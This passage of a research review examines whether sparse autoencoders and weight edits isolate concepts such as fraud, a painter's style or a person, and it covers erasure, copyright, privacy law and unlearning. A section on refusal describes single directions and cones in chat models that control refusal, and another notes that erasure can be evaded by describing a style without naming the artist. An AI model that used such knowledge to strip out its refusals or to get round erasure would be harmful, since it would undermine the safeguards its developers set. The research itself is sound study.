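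An SAE can also miss a feature that the model uses. The same part of GPT-2 Small represents both the correct name for the model to give and the repeated name, and removing either changed the model's preference between the two names by about the same amount. The SAEs often had a latent for each of the 216 possible correct names, but they never had more than 22 for the repeated names, however the researchers adjusted the training. The vectors for the repeated names were slightly shorter, and the SAEs found more of these names when the researchers shrank the vectors for the correct names.

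A limit on the number of active latents can have a similar effect. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves, for one simple kind of SAE, that if some inputs contain more features than the number of latents allowed to fire, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so some small change to it lowers the error. Suppose two features at right angles each have strength 1, and only one latent may fire. If the first feature's latent turns towards the second feature by a small angle $\varepsilon$, the squared error falls by $\sin 2\varepsilon$ on inputs with both features and rises by $\sin^2\varepsilon$ on inputs with the first feature alone. For an angle of 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, the fall is 0.10 and the rise is 0.0025. The turn therefore lowers the average error unless the first feature occurs alone more than about 40 times as often as both occur together, and even then a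 smaller turn would lower it.

### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

A defender of SAEs might reply that they do well on standard tests, so their latents must correspond to something in the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this reply by restricting what an SAE could learn. They gave each latent a random decoder direction and, throughout training, kept the direction's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more. They then compared these SAEs with ordinary ones:

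| Test | Nearly random directions | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, as rated by a language model | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about a subject and leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An SAE has tens of thousands of latents, so one of them can correlate with a concept by chance. A good detection score therefore doesn't show that the SAE has found a feature of the model. The interpretability score gives every latent equal weight, but Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that the latents accounting for the largest share of the activity tend to be harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest.

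However, "nearly random" is a somewhat misleading description of the restricted SAEs. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in another direction, learned during training. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since random directions in this model's activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Learning the directions therefore matters, but the tests are poor at showing how much of a good score comes from it.

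In another experiment, researchers built the data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, so they could check which ones the SAEs recovered. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. If SAEs behave the same way on real models, they are most likely to miss rare categories, and fraud is presumably rare in ordinary text.

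### What a better probe shows

SAE latents have no consistent advantage over simpler methods for detecting a category that someone can already name. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared probes trained on latents with probes trained directly on activations, using 113 datasets. It also tested conditions in which SAEs might have been expected to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. Probes trained on latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods didn't reliably improve on the ordinary probes alone.

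When a probe detects fraud well but no single SAE latent does, the activations contain the information and the SAE has not captured it in one latent. This weakens the case that the model itself represents fraud in fragments, since the SAE may have introduced them. But it doesn't show that the model has one feature for fraud, because a probe can add up separate directions that the model never combines.

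### Agreement between training runs

If latents were features of the model, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, shared only about 30% of their latents. Other comparisons have found much closer agreement. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the difference.

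They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if some latent there had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended heavily on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Average number of active latents | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
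|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 72% | 2.8% | 0.876 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3.4% | 0.884 |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 9.8% | 0.892 |

Measured agreement also depends on the statistic used. In the TopK SAEs, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, although only 52% of latents were stable. A researcher who trained only two of these SAEs would probably report that about three quarters of the latents matched. Layer, dictionary size and the threshold for a match also affect the result, so studies can report very different levels of agreement without contradicting one another.

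Researchers may also mean different things when they say that two latents match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or have directions at right angles and always fire together. Suppose one SAE has a latent for fraud, and another divides it into four latents with the same direction, each responsible for a quarter of the activity. Each of the four has a similarity of 1 to the original when compared by direction, but only 0.5 when compared by when they fire.

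Few of the unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment reappeared individually, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Suppose, for example, that the latents of one SAE include the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and those of another include (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The directions within each set are at right angles to each other, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. The highest cosine similarity between directions from different sets is 0.67, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7. A developer who removed one direction would get a different result from each SAE, but removing the whole space would have the same effect with either.

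The researchers reproduced this pattern with artificial data. They made 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a single plane. Features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, while those inside it reappeared about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that crowding features into a small space is enough to cause instability, but instability in real models may have other causes too.

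Better training can increase agreement, as *Aligned Training* (2026) did by tying each latent's encoder to its decoder. But more training alone doesn't remove the problem, since the share of unstable latents in the TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

Stable latents are better evidence about the model than unstable ones. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much more, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for how rarely those fire. Stable latents were also more likely to respond to phrases and broader groups of meanings, whereas many unstable ones responded to fragments of words or punctuation. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although many still scored high for interpretability. Reappearance across runs therefore distinguished the trained model from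 the untrained one, which interpretability scores alone would not have done.

### Circles and curves

Some of the splitting occurs because SAEs represent features as straight lines, while some of the model's representations are curved. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) describes a circle on which some language models place the days of the week, and a similar circle for months, with December next to January. When the researchers altered activations within the circle of days, the models' answers to questions such as "Which day comes two days after Monday?" changed accordingly.

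Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs represent such shapes, which they call manifolds. They describe three outcomes:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents fires for every point on the curve, and the strengths of the latents give the position.
- **Shattering:** each latent fires on its own stretch of the curve, and few of them fire together.
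- **Dilution:** many redundant latents with overlapping stretches fire together, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

A circle with a radius of 1 shows why an SAE might shatter the week. Let the activation for a day at angle $\theta$ be

$$h = \cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are directions at right angles. Four latents, pointing along $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$, can reconstruct every day perfectly. The sum of their strengths is $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which averages about 1.27 over seven evenly spaced days. An SAE with a separate latent for each day also reconstructs every day perfectly, but the sum is always 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven latents over four, though the model uses only one two-dimensional circle.

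Bhalla and colleagues found mostly dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested five types of SAE on concepts such as days, years, colours and temperature, and the SAEs needed many more latents to reconstruct each concept's shape than the shape had dimensions. Individual latents often responded most to particular days, but the model's output changed smoothly when the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday. The researchers suggest that dilution also explains some of the disagreement between training runs, since a curve can be divided into pieces in many equally good ways.

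Latents that share a curve need not point in similar directions, so comparing directions is a poor way to group them. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping them by which latents tend to fire together and which tend to exclude one another. This method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. The researchers call the method a workaround because latents that respond to several things make the groups unreliable.

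However, the week may not be one continuous variable. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that a position between two days on the circle has its own meaning, though it doesn't deny that the circle exists. There are only seven days, so a model could represent them as separate points that happen to lie on a ring, perhaps because of correlations in its training data. Days are unusually likely to be represented this way, so the finding may not extend to quantities such as temperature.

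Bhalla and colleagues also found a curve for age. A statute that protects people under 18 applies to one stretch of that curve. An SAE might cover the stretch with several latents, and nothing in its training would make one of them stop at 18. The model could represent age coherently even if the SAE had no latent that matched the legal category of minors.

### Refusal and harmfulness

Studies of how chatbots refuse harmful requests provide evidence about fragmentation without relying on SAEs. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction in each of 13 open chat models that largely controlled whether the model refused. Adding the direction could make a model refuse a harmless request. At the time, refusal looked like an unusually clear case of a behaviour with a single representation.

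But finding one direction that works doesn't show that it is the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues searched for others and found cones of them. A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding a few basic directions with zero or positive weights. They also found directions whose effects on refusal were independent. Directions at right angles are not always independent, because a change along one can alter the activation along another in later layers. An experiment that stops after finding one direction can therefore make a behaviour look simpler than it is.

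Refusal also differs from the judgement that a request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found different directions for the two, which were clearest at different tokens of the prompt. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless requests as harmful, while adding the refusal direction made them refuse without changing that judgement. A policy might label both "safety", but in these models recognising harm and refusing can change separately. This division belongs to the model, since the researchers found it by changing activations and observing different effects, without using an SAE.

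### A small part with most of the effect

Even when a concept has a definite vector, most of the vector may have little to do with the behaviour that a developer wants to change. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary by calculating how a small change in an activation affects the model's tendency to produce that token now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They use the name "J-space" for the set of points that can be made by adding a few of these directions with no negative weights.

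They then took the model's activation just before it answered a prompt such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting concept vector into a part in the J-space, built from up to 16 token directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the representation of its chosen item for that of another, scaling each change to the same size. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used the J-space parts and in 5% when they used the remainders. Swapping the token directions themselves succeeded in 88%. The remainders' small effect disappeared when the researchers prevented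 them from changing the J-space in later layers.

An SAE could therefore reconstruct about 93% of a concept vector's variance and still leave out nearly everything that affects what the model reports. A dictionary might also contain dozens of latents for a concept, most of which describe the part that has little effect on those reports. Counting latents doesn't show how many of them affect a behaviour, or how strongly.

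The swap experiment tested only what the model reports about its thoughts, and other behaviour may depend on the remainder. In another experiment, the model read a passage in the past tense and had to predict the next word. Its prediction fitted the tense, but the word "past" didn't appear among the strongest J-space readings until the researchers asked when the events took place. So the model can use a property without representing its name in the J-space. If deception worked the same way, removing the J-space part might stop a model from reporting deception without stopping it from deceiving. The method also works less well for concepts that don't correspond to a single token, which may include many legal ones.

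### Inferring fragmentation from a dictionary

Finding five latents for fraud is a good reason not to edit the model by switching off just one of them. But it can't establish that the model itself lacks a unified representation of fraud, as GPT-2's representation of a name's position shows.

The case that the fragments belong to the model would be stronger if the same five latents reappeared across training runs and types of SAE, and if changing each one affected the model differently, as happens with harmfulness and refusal. Agreement between runs alone would not be enough, because a sparsity penalty pushes every SAE trained with it toward splitting features.

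A researcher could test this directly, without the dictionary, by finding a direction or a small space from examples of phishing and fake invoices, then checking whether changing it also changes how the model handles investment scams. If it does, the model's treatment of these kinds of fraud is at least partly shared, even if the SAE gives each its own latent. If it doesn't, and directions found from investment scams have no effect on phishing either, the split probably belongs to the model. Either result could depend on the examples and on how the researcher made the change, so the test would need repeating with other kinds of fraud.

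## An artist's style

A researcher who studies fraud can use a legal definition to label examples. Copyright law has no such definition of an artist's style, because it protects works but generally not styles. A company that wants to stop its image generator from imitating a living painter therefore has to decide for itself what to remove.

### What copyright protects

Section 102 of the US Copyright Act protects original works in a tangible form, such as a painting. It excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Courts generally treat style as unprotected, so a painter can hold the copyright in a picture of a harbour but not in the practice of painting harbours in short violet strokes. A plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant copied protected parts of a particular work and that the result is substantially similar to it.

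Style can still count as evidence of infringement. *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987) concerned a film poster that resembled Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover showing the rest of the world as seen from Manhattan. The court called style one ingredient of expression. It found infringement because the poster shared the cover's sketchy style, its layout and many details of its buildings. Using the same style for a different scene would probably not have infringed.

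Artists have asked for more protection than this. They told the US Copyright Office that AI systems let anyone produce cheap imitations of their work, often by typing the artist's name, and that these imitations compete with the originals. The Office took the complaint seriously in the first part of its report on AI (July 2024), but did not recommend a new right in artistic style. The third part (May 2025), on training, accepted that copyright does not protect style as such. But it argued that stylistic imitation can harm an artist's market and so weaken a developer's claim of fair use, the defence that permits some copying without a licence. Two federal judges disagreed about a similar argument in cases about books in June 2025. William Alsup rejected it in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Vince Chhabria thought it could often succeed, but found in *Kadrey v. Meta* that the plaintiffs had not offered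 enough evidence.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The first class action by artists against image-generation companies, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, began in January 2023. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the judge has moved the next major hearing to 29 September 2027 and has set no trial date. The artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway for copyright infringement. They also have claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. The one closest to a claim over style treats the recurring visual elements of an artist's work as trade dress, a look that buyers associate with one source. Whether buyers make that association is an extrinsic fact, like a licence.

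In another pending case, the parties dispute where style ends and expression begins. EVOX, which owns about 104,000 photographs of cars, says that Stability AI trained on them and that the outputs copy them. Stability replies that EVOX is trying to protect a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. When PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) appeared, the court had not ruled and the hearing was set for 11 January 2027.

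A freelance artist claimed that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make book covers derived from his artwork. A New York federal judge dismissed the claims for now because he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have an easier argument against Midjourney, because their complaints name characters such as Darth Vader, and copyright can protect a distinctive character. That case is still at the evidence stage. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order requiring Midjourney to copy its training images and videos into storage that the studios' lawyers control. In England, the High Court rejected Getty Images' copyright claim against Stability AI in 2025. It held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because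 the model did not store Getty's photographs. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

None of these courts has held that imitating a style alone infringes copyright. The courts ask whether someone copied particular works, while the artists also object to competition from pictures that copy no particular work.

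### The name and the look

Engineers usually start from a third thing, the artist's name. Typing "Claude Monet" into a prompt can produce a pale palette, short broken brushstrokes, water lilies and haystacks, and scenes of late nineteenth-century France. It is useful for a model to represent these properties separately, because other prompts mention haystacks or pale colours without Monet. The name may then work mainly by triggering them together. If so, a researcher could find a clean representation of the name even though the model had no single feature for the style.

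In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), Tian, Nan and colleagues found something like this in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained a sparse autoencoder on prompts that included 200 artists' names, each in 35 templates. For each name, they selected the latents that fired most strongly on any of its tokens. They then removed from this selection any latents they had also selected for concepts they wanted to keep, and scaled down the rest.

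They used this method to erase 100 artists at once and measured the result with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. A CLIP score measures how similar a picture is to a text, here on a scale where 100 would be a perfect match. The average score for the erased artists fell from 29.7 to 19.9, while the average for 100 other artists stayed at 29.0.

The second number is less impressive than it looks, because the system changes the text encoder only when a prompt seems to contain one of the targets. The unchanged score therefore shows that the check can distinguish names, which is easier than separating styles. The autoencoder was also trained only on text, so it could find latents for the word "Monet", but the brushwork has to come from the network that generates the image.

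Style also differs from an object such as a cat because brushwork covers the whole picture, while the object occupies only part of it. Receler, an older method in the same comparison, finds the pixels that contain the unwanted concept and changes those. It failed to remove the styles, and Tian and colleagues suspect the pixel mask was the reason.

### Measuring a style

Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, used a classifier instead of a similarity score to choose the best match for a picture from 1,119 artists in the WikiArt collection. They checked that the classifier was more than 99% accurate on the four painters whose styles they planned to erase: Van Gogh, Picasso, Monet and Pollock.

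This test makes it hard for a style to count as recognized, and so easy for it to count as erased. If an edit turns a Monet into a picture that the classifier labels as Alfred Sisley, a fellow impressionist, the erasure counts as a success, even though the palette and brushwork may be nearly the same. The similarity score avoids this problem, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 processes prompts with CLIP's own text encoder, so the model and the score may misrepresent what a painter's name stands for in the same way.

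Both benchmarks compare a picture with an artist's name. A court would compare it with one of the painter's works, and an economist estimating lost sales would compare it with what buyers would otherwise have bought. A good result on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an edit would satisfy a judge or a painter.

### How an edit redirects a name

Many erasure methods change the cross-attention weights, which carry information from the prompt into the picture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, describe a common version. Let $c_1$ be the vector for the artist's name and $c_*$ the vector for a replacement, called the anchor. The columns of $C_0$ are the vectors of concepts to keep. The engineer looks for a change $\Delta$ to the weights $W$ that minimises

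$$\|(W+\Delta)c_1 - Wc_*\|^2 + \|\Delta C_0\|^2$$

The first term is small when the edited model processes the name as the original model processed the anchor, and the second is small when the edit barely affects the listed concepts.

A simplified case shows what such an edit does to prompts that are on neither list. Ignore the second term, and suppose that all the vectors have length 1. The smallest change that redirects the name exactly is $\Delta = W(c_* - c_1)c_1^\top$. For any other text with vector $c$, the output then shifts by

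$$\Delta c = (c_1 \cdot c)\,W(c_* - c_1)$$

This shift equals the name's shift multiplied by the text's cosine similarity to the name. Another painter whose name has a similarity of 0.7 gets 70% of the shift, even though nobody requested that painter's removal. A description of the style with a similarity of 0.2 gets only 20%. SPEED prevents the unintended shift for painters on the list by searching for changes that don't affect them.

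The engineer also has to choose the anchor. Monet's name could become "painting", "impressionist painting" or "French landscape", and each choice produces a different edit. Chatthee and colleagues say the right replacement is inherently subjective and leave the choice to the user. Their method pushes the name away from its old meaning, but it penalises the edit if the name keeps less than 40% of its original similarity to the anchor. With "impressionist painting" as the anchor, the training would therefore preserve part of Monet's style.

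### What the erasure results cover

Most of the evidence comes from a few famous painters. Chatthee and colleagues chose four, partly because an earlier study had tested style only on Van Gogh. Van Gogh is a convenient choice because image generators are trained on many captioned images of his paintings. But his work has long been out of copyright, and the artists now in court are living illustrators whose names appear much less often in training data.

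Erasure is also hard to test on a style that the model cannot draw. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) left style out of its benchmark for this reason. Other researchers had relied on a list of artists whose styles Stable Diffusion 1.4 could supposedly reproduce. Tu and colleagues found that, apart from a few artists such as Van Gogh and Monet, the results depended heavily on the random starting noise and most were unsatisfactory. If a model rarely produces a style before an edit, the style's absence afterwards is weak evidence that the edit removed it. This casts some doubt on tests with 100 names, including the one by Tian and colleagues. However, Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and newer models may render many more styles.

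Carter (2025), in *ACE*, calls style "arguably the hardest task" in concept erasure. After the edit, a request for a Van Gogh produced a painting that looked more like the work of a random impressionist. The average CLIP similarity fell from 0.31 to 0.06 for the erased artists and stayed around 0.29 for the artists Carter kept. These numbers deserve little weight because the paper gives the number of erased artists as 100 in one place and 10 in another, and its references to result tables are broken. But the description of the outputs is plausible, and it raises the question, which Carter also asks, of whether the edit erased the style or only altered it, since the result is still a painting in a related style.

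Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, give separate results for five painters in a video generator, Wan2.2-5B. Their method, CLEAR, trains a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder and searches for the layer where prompts with the concept differ most clearly from prompts without it. The style score measures how well the videos match the painter's style, and the content score how well they keep the rest of the scene:

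| Painter | Style score before | Style score after | Content score before | Content score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso | 0.180 | 0.140 | 0.184 | 0.166 |
| Van Gogh | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.169 | 0.152 |
| Rembrandt | 0.157 | 0.059 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Warhol | 0.145 | 0.067 | 0.193 | 0.180 |
| Caravaggio | 0.195 | 0.106 | 0.180 | 0.154 |

The style score fell by about half for most of the painters but by only 23% for Picasso. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that Picasso worked in several very different styles, so his name does not stand for one look. Rembrandt's result is the best evidence here that an edit can separate style from content, because his style score fell by 62% and the content score did not fall. A negative prompt, a simpler method that tells the system what to avoid, raised the style score for four of the five painters.

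### What a correct edit would remove

Suppose a living painter asks a company to remove her style. Her objection, copyright law and an edit to her name give different answers for the same outputs:

| Output | Would she object? | Could it infringe her copyright? | Would an edit to her name stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A near copy of one painting, requested by its title | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
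| A new scene in her manner, requested by her name | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if the edit works |
| The same new scene, requested by a description | Yes | Usually not | Probably not |
| A picture in the manner of her school, requested by the school's name | Perhaps not | Usually not | It shouldn't, but it might |

Removing one artist's style from a model can be hard when she shares most of it with her school. Around 1911, Picasso and Georges Braque painted cubist pictures so alike that many viewers cannot tell them apart. If an edit removes everything that makes those pictures look like Picasso's, it also removes Braque's style, and the model can no longer produce a cubist portrait. If the edit leaves everything the two painters share, users can still get pictures that look like Picasso's by asking for cubism.

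Even if a model represented cubism with a single direction that passed every test of a match, removing that direction would affect the whole school, while the request concerns only one painter. Under a rule against using painters' names, a correct edit would break the model's link between "Picasso" and the look, and leave its representation of cubism unchanged. Under copyright law, a correct edit would remove only the model's ability to reproduce particular paintings. Which paintings would depend on the country, since Picasso's rights in France last until the end of 2043, while many of his early works are already free to copy in the United States.

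The list of concepts to keep can determine, without anyone noticing, which latents are treated as part of an artist's style. If Braque is on the list, Tian and colleagues' procedure would keep any cubism latent that it had selected for both Braque and the target artist, but it could remove the same latent if the list included no cubists. CLEAR has a similar weakness because it mainly removes latents that seldom fire on prompts without the target concept. If those prompts contain no paintings by other people, latents for painting in general may look specific to the target artist.

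The opposite problem is that an edit to an artist's name may miss prompts that leave the name out. A user who wants an image in Van Gogh's style can ask for a village at night in thick, swirling strokes of blue and yellow. By the formula above, the edit affects this prompt only as far as its vector resembles the name's. With SPEED's constraint, the edit may not affect the prompt at all. If the description's vector is a weighted sum of vectors on the list to keep, such as those for night skies and thick paint, an edit that has no effect on those vectors has no effect on the description either.

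Carter tried to close this gap by also training on prompts that describe a concept without naming it. In a test on celebrities, leaving these prompts out of training raised the recognition rate after erasure from 1.2% to 8%, but Carter reports no such comparison for styles. Tian and colleagues and Chatthee and colleagues tested their methods against evasive prompts for nudity, not for style. So there is little evidence about how well style erasure works when a user describes a style without naming the artist.

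More training on descriptions could make the edit stronger, but it would also have to weaken the model's ability to produce swirling strokes or blue and yellow nights, which other artists and users are free to use. For Van Gogh, an edit that matched copyright law would remove nothing, since even a perfect copy of *The Starry Night* is lawful. For the living painter, it would stop near copies of her works, whatever the prompt. A company could check for near copies by comparing each output with her paintings before releasing it, even if the model had no feature for her style.

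## An individual person

The painter who can't stop a company from imitating her style has stronger rights over her name, face and life history. She may be able to object to a computer-generated copy of her face, sue over a false statement, or make the company erase data about her. Each of these rights covers a different set of facts about her.

### Three kinds of law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone can be identifiable without a name, for example by their job title and village. Article 9 adds protection for sensitive data, such as data about health or sexual orientation. Article 17 lets people have their data erased in certain circumstances, with exceptions for freedom of expression and historical research.

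Regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter view. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the data from it or obtain the data through queries. The test is whether people can get the data out of the model, so a company doesn't pass it by showing that no latent stands for a particular person.

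Likeness laws protect a person's recognisable image or voice. In the United States, state rights of publicity mostly cover commercial uses, and newer laws deal with digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated copies. The Copyright Office report that declined to recommend a right in style recommended a federal replica law that would protect everyone, not only celebrities. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a federal right over replicas, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. The federal Take It Down Act covers replicas only if they are intimate images, and its removal duty for online platforms began in May 2026. California has restricted replicas of dead celebrities in films and recordings since January 2025, and Denmark's government proposed a right that would last for 50 years after death.

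Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT's answer to a journalist described him as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer.

| | Data protection (GDPR) | Likeness and replica laws | Defamation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover true information? | Yes | Yes | No |
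| Does it protect the dead? | No | In some places | Usually not |
| Which extrinsic facts matter? | The company's legal ground for using the data | Consent and the purpose of the use | Truth, fault and how readers understood the statement |

If a chatbot gives out the painter's correct home address, she may have a claim under the GDPR but not for defamation. If it invents a criminal conviction for her, she may have both claims, because the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate.

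### Neurons for people and latents for known names

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that a model can have one unit for one person. In CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, some neurons responded to a particular famous person in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. But the Donald Trump neuron also responded, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence, and the Hitler neuron responded to Nazi symbols and German food, so these neurons were too broad to represent only the person.

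Language models also have latents that mark whether the model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an item known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for SAE latents that fired on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. One latent fired on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

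When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" latent in the smaller chat model, the model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" latent made it invent facts about a nonexistent player. The changes were large, about twice the length of a typical activation, and the effects were weaker in larger models.

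A latent of this kind is shared by everyone the model recognises, so removing it would not remove one particular person. It also responds to a name, which several people can share. Michael Jordan, for example, is the name of both a basketball player and a leading machine learning researcher.

### The reversal curse

A model that can give a fact about someone may still fail to identify the person from that fact. More generally, a model trained on "A is B" may fail on "B is A", which Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. When they asked GPT-4 about many celebrities and their parents, it correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of reversed ones like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

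The gap has since narrowed but not disappeared. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could supply each fact when given the article's text up to that point, since success suggests that the model has stored the fact. For stored facts, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions asked in the article's direction and 74% of reversed ones. Letting the model reason before answering cut the difference from about 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder.

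Wikipedia facts may appear elsewhere in the training data in the opposite order, so controlled experiments are a stricter test. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on descriptions of invented celebrities, always giving the name first. Training the model to reason raised its score well above chance when it had to find a name from a description. The model proposed names and checked them, but it still did much worse than a model with all the facts in its prompt. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that a small model succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks after a change to its fine-tuning data.

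The reversal curse does little to protect privacy. Someone with a description of a person and a short list of candidates can ask the model to pick the matching name from the list, which is easier for the model than recalling the name from the description alone.

A model may not have one representation of a person. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained small language models on artificial facts. The models learned to reverse facts well when each person had a single built-in vector, but they never succeeded when they had to work from two-word names. Wang and Sun suggest that a model represents the same person in one way when reading the name and in another when about to produce it. If so, editing the first representation could leave the second unchanged.

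### Making a language model forget someone

Researchers call the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model unlearning. One approach uses the latents for known and unknown names. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, retrain the model so that it treats the target, such as Stephen King, as a stranger. If $K$ is the set of "known" latents and $U$ the set of "unknown" ones, they minimise

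$$\sum_{j \in K} \max(z_j + c,\, 0) + \sum_{j \in U} \max(c - z_j,\, 0)$$

where $z_j$ is a latent's strength before the step that turns negative values into 0, and $c$ sets how far to push. The loss reaches 0 when every "known" latent is at $-c$ or below and every "unknown" one is at $c$ or above, so training has a definite place to stop. On a benchmark of 200 real people, the method substantially reduced correct answers about the targets without much damage to other knowledge.

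But the loss uses only the activation at the last token of the name, so it does not directly change how the model handles a question that leaves the name out, such as one about the author of *The Shining*. Facts may also be harder to remove than names. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports that an unlearning step raised the prediction error on proper nouns more than twice as much as on common nouns, which often carry the facts.

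The examples used for unlearning may also not match what the model has learned. In *TOFU*, a benchmark of invented authors, one question concerns an author's gender identity. *Confess What You Know* (2026) shows that after unlearning with two different sets of examples, the model still described her as part of the LGBTQ+ community. For a real author, this description would be sensitive data under Article 9.

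Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, built the most direct test of whether anything of the person remains. They invented 60 people, each with 24 images such as faces, fingerprints and personal documents, and trained models that accept both images and text on their profiles. They then applied seven unlearning methods and tried to recover the forgotten people by other routes, such as a document with the name masked or a relationship to someone else. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one of the more selective methods, which changes only parameters tied to language, after it had removed five people from two sizes of the same model:

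| Model and test | Before learning the profiles | After learning them | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
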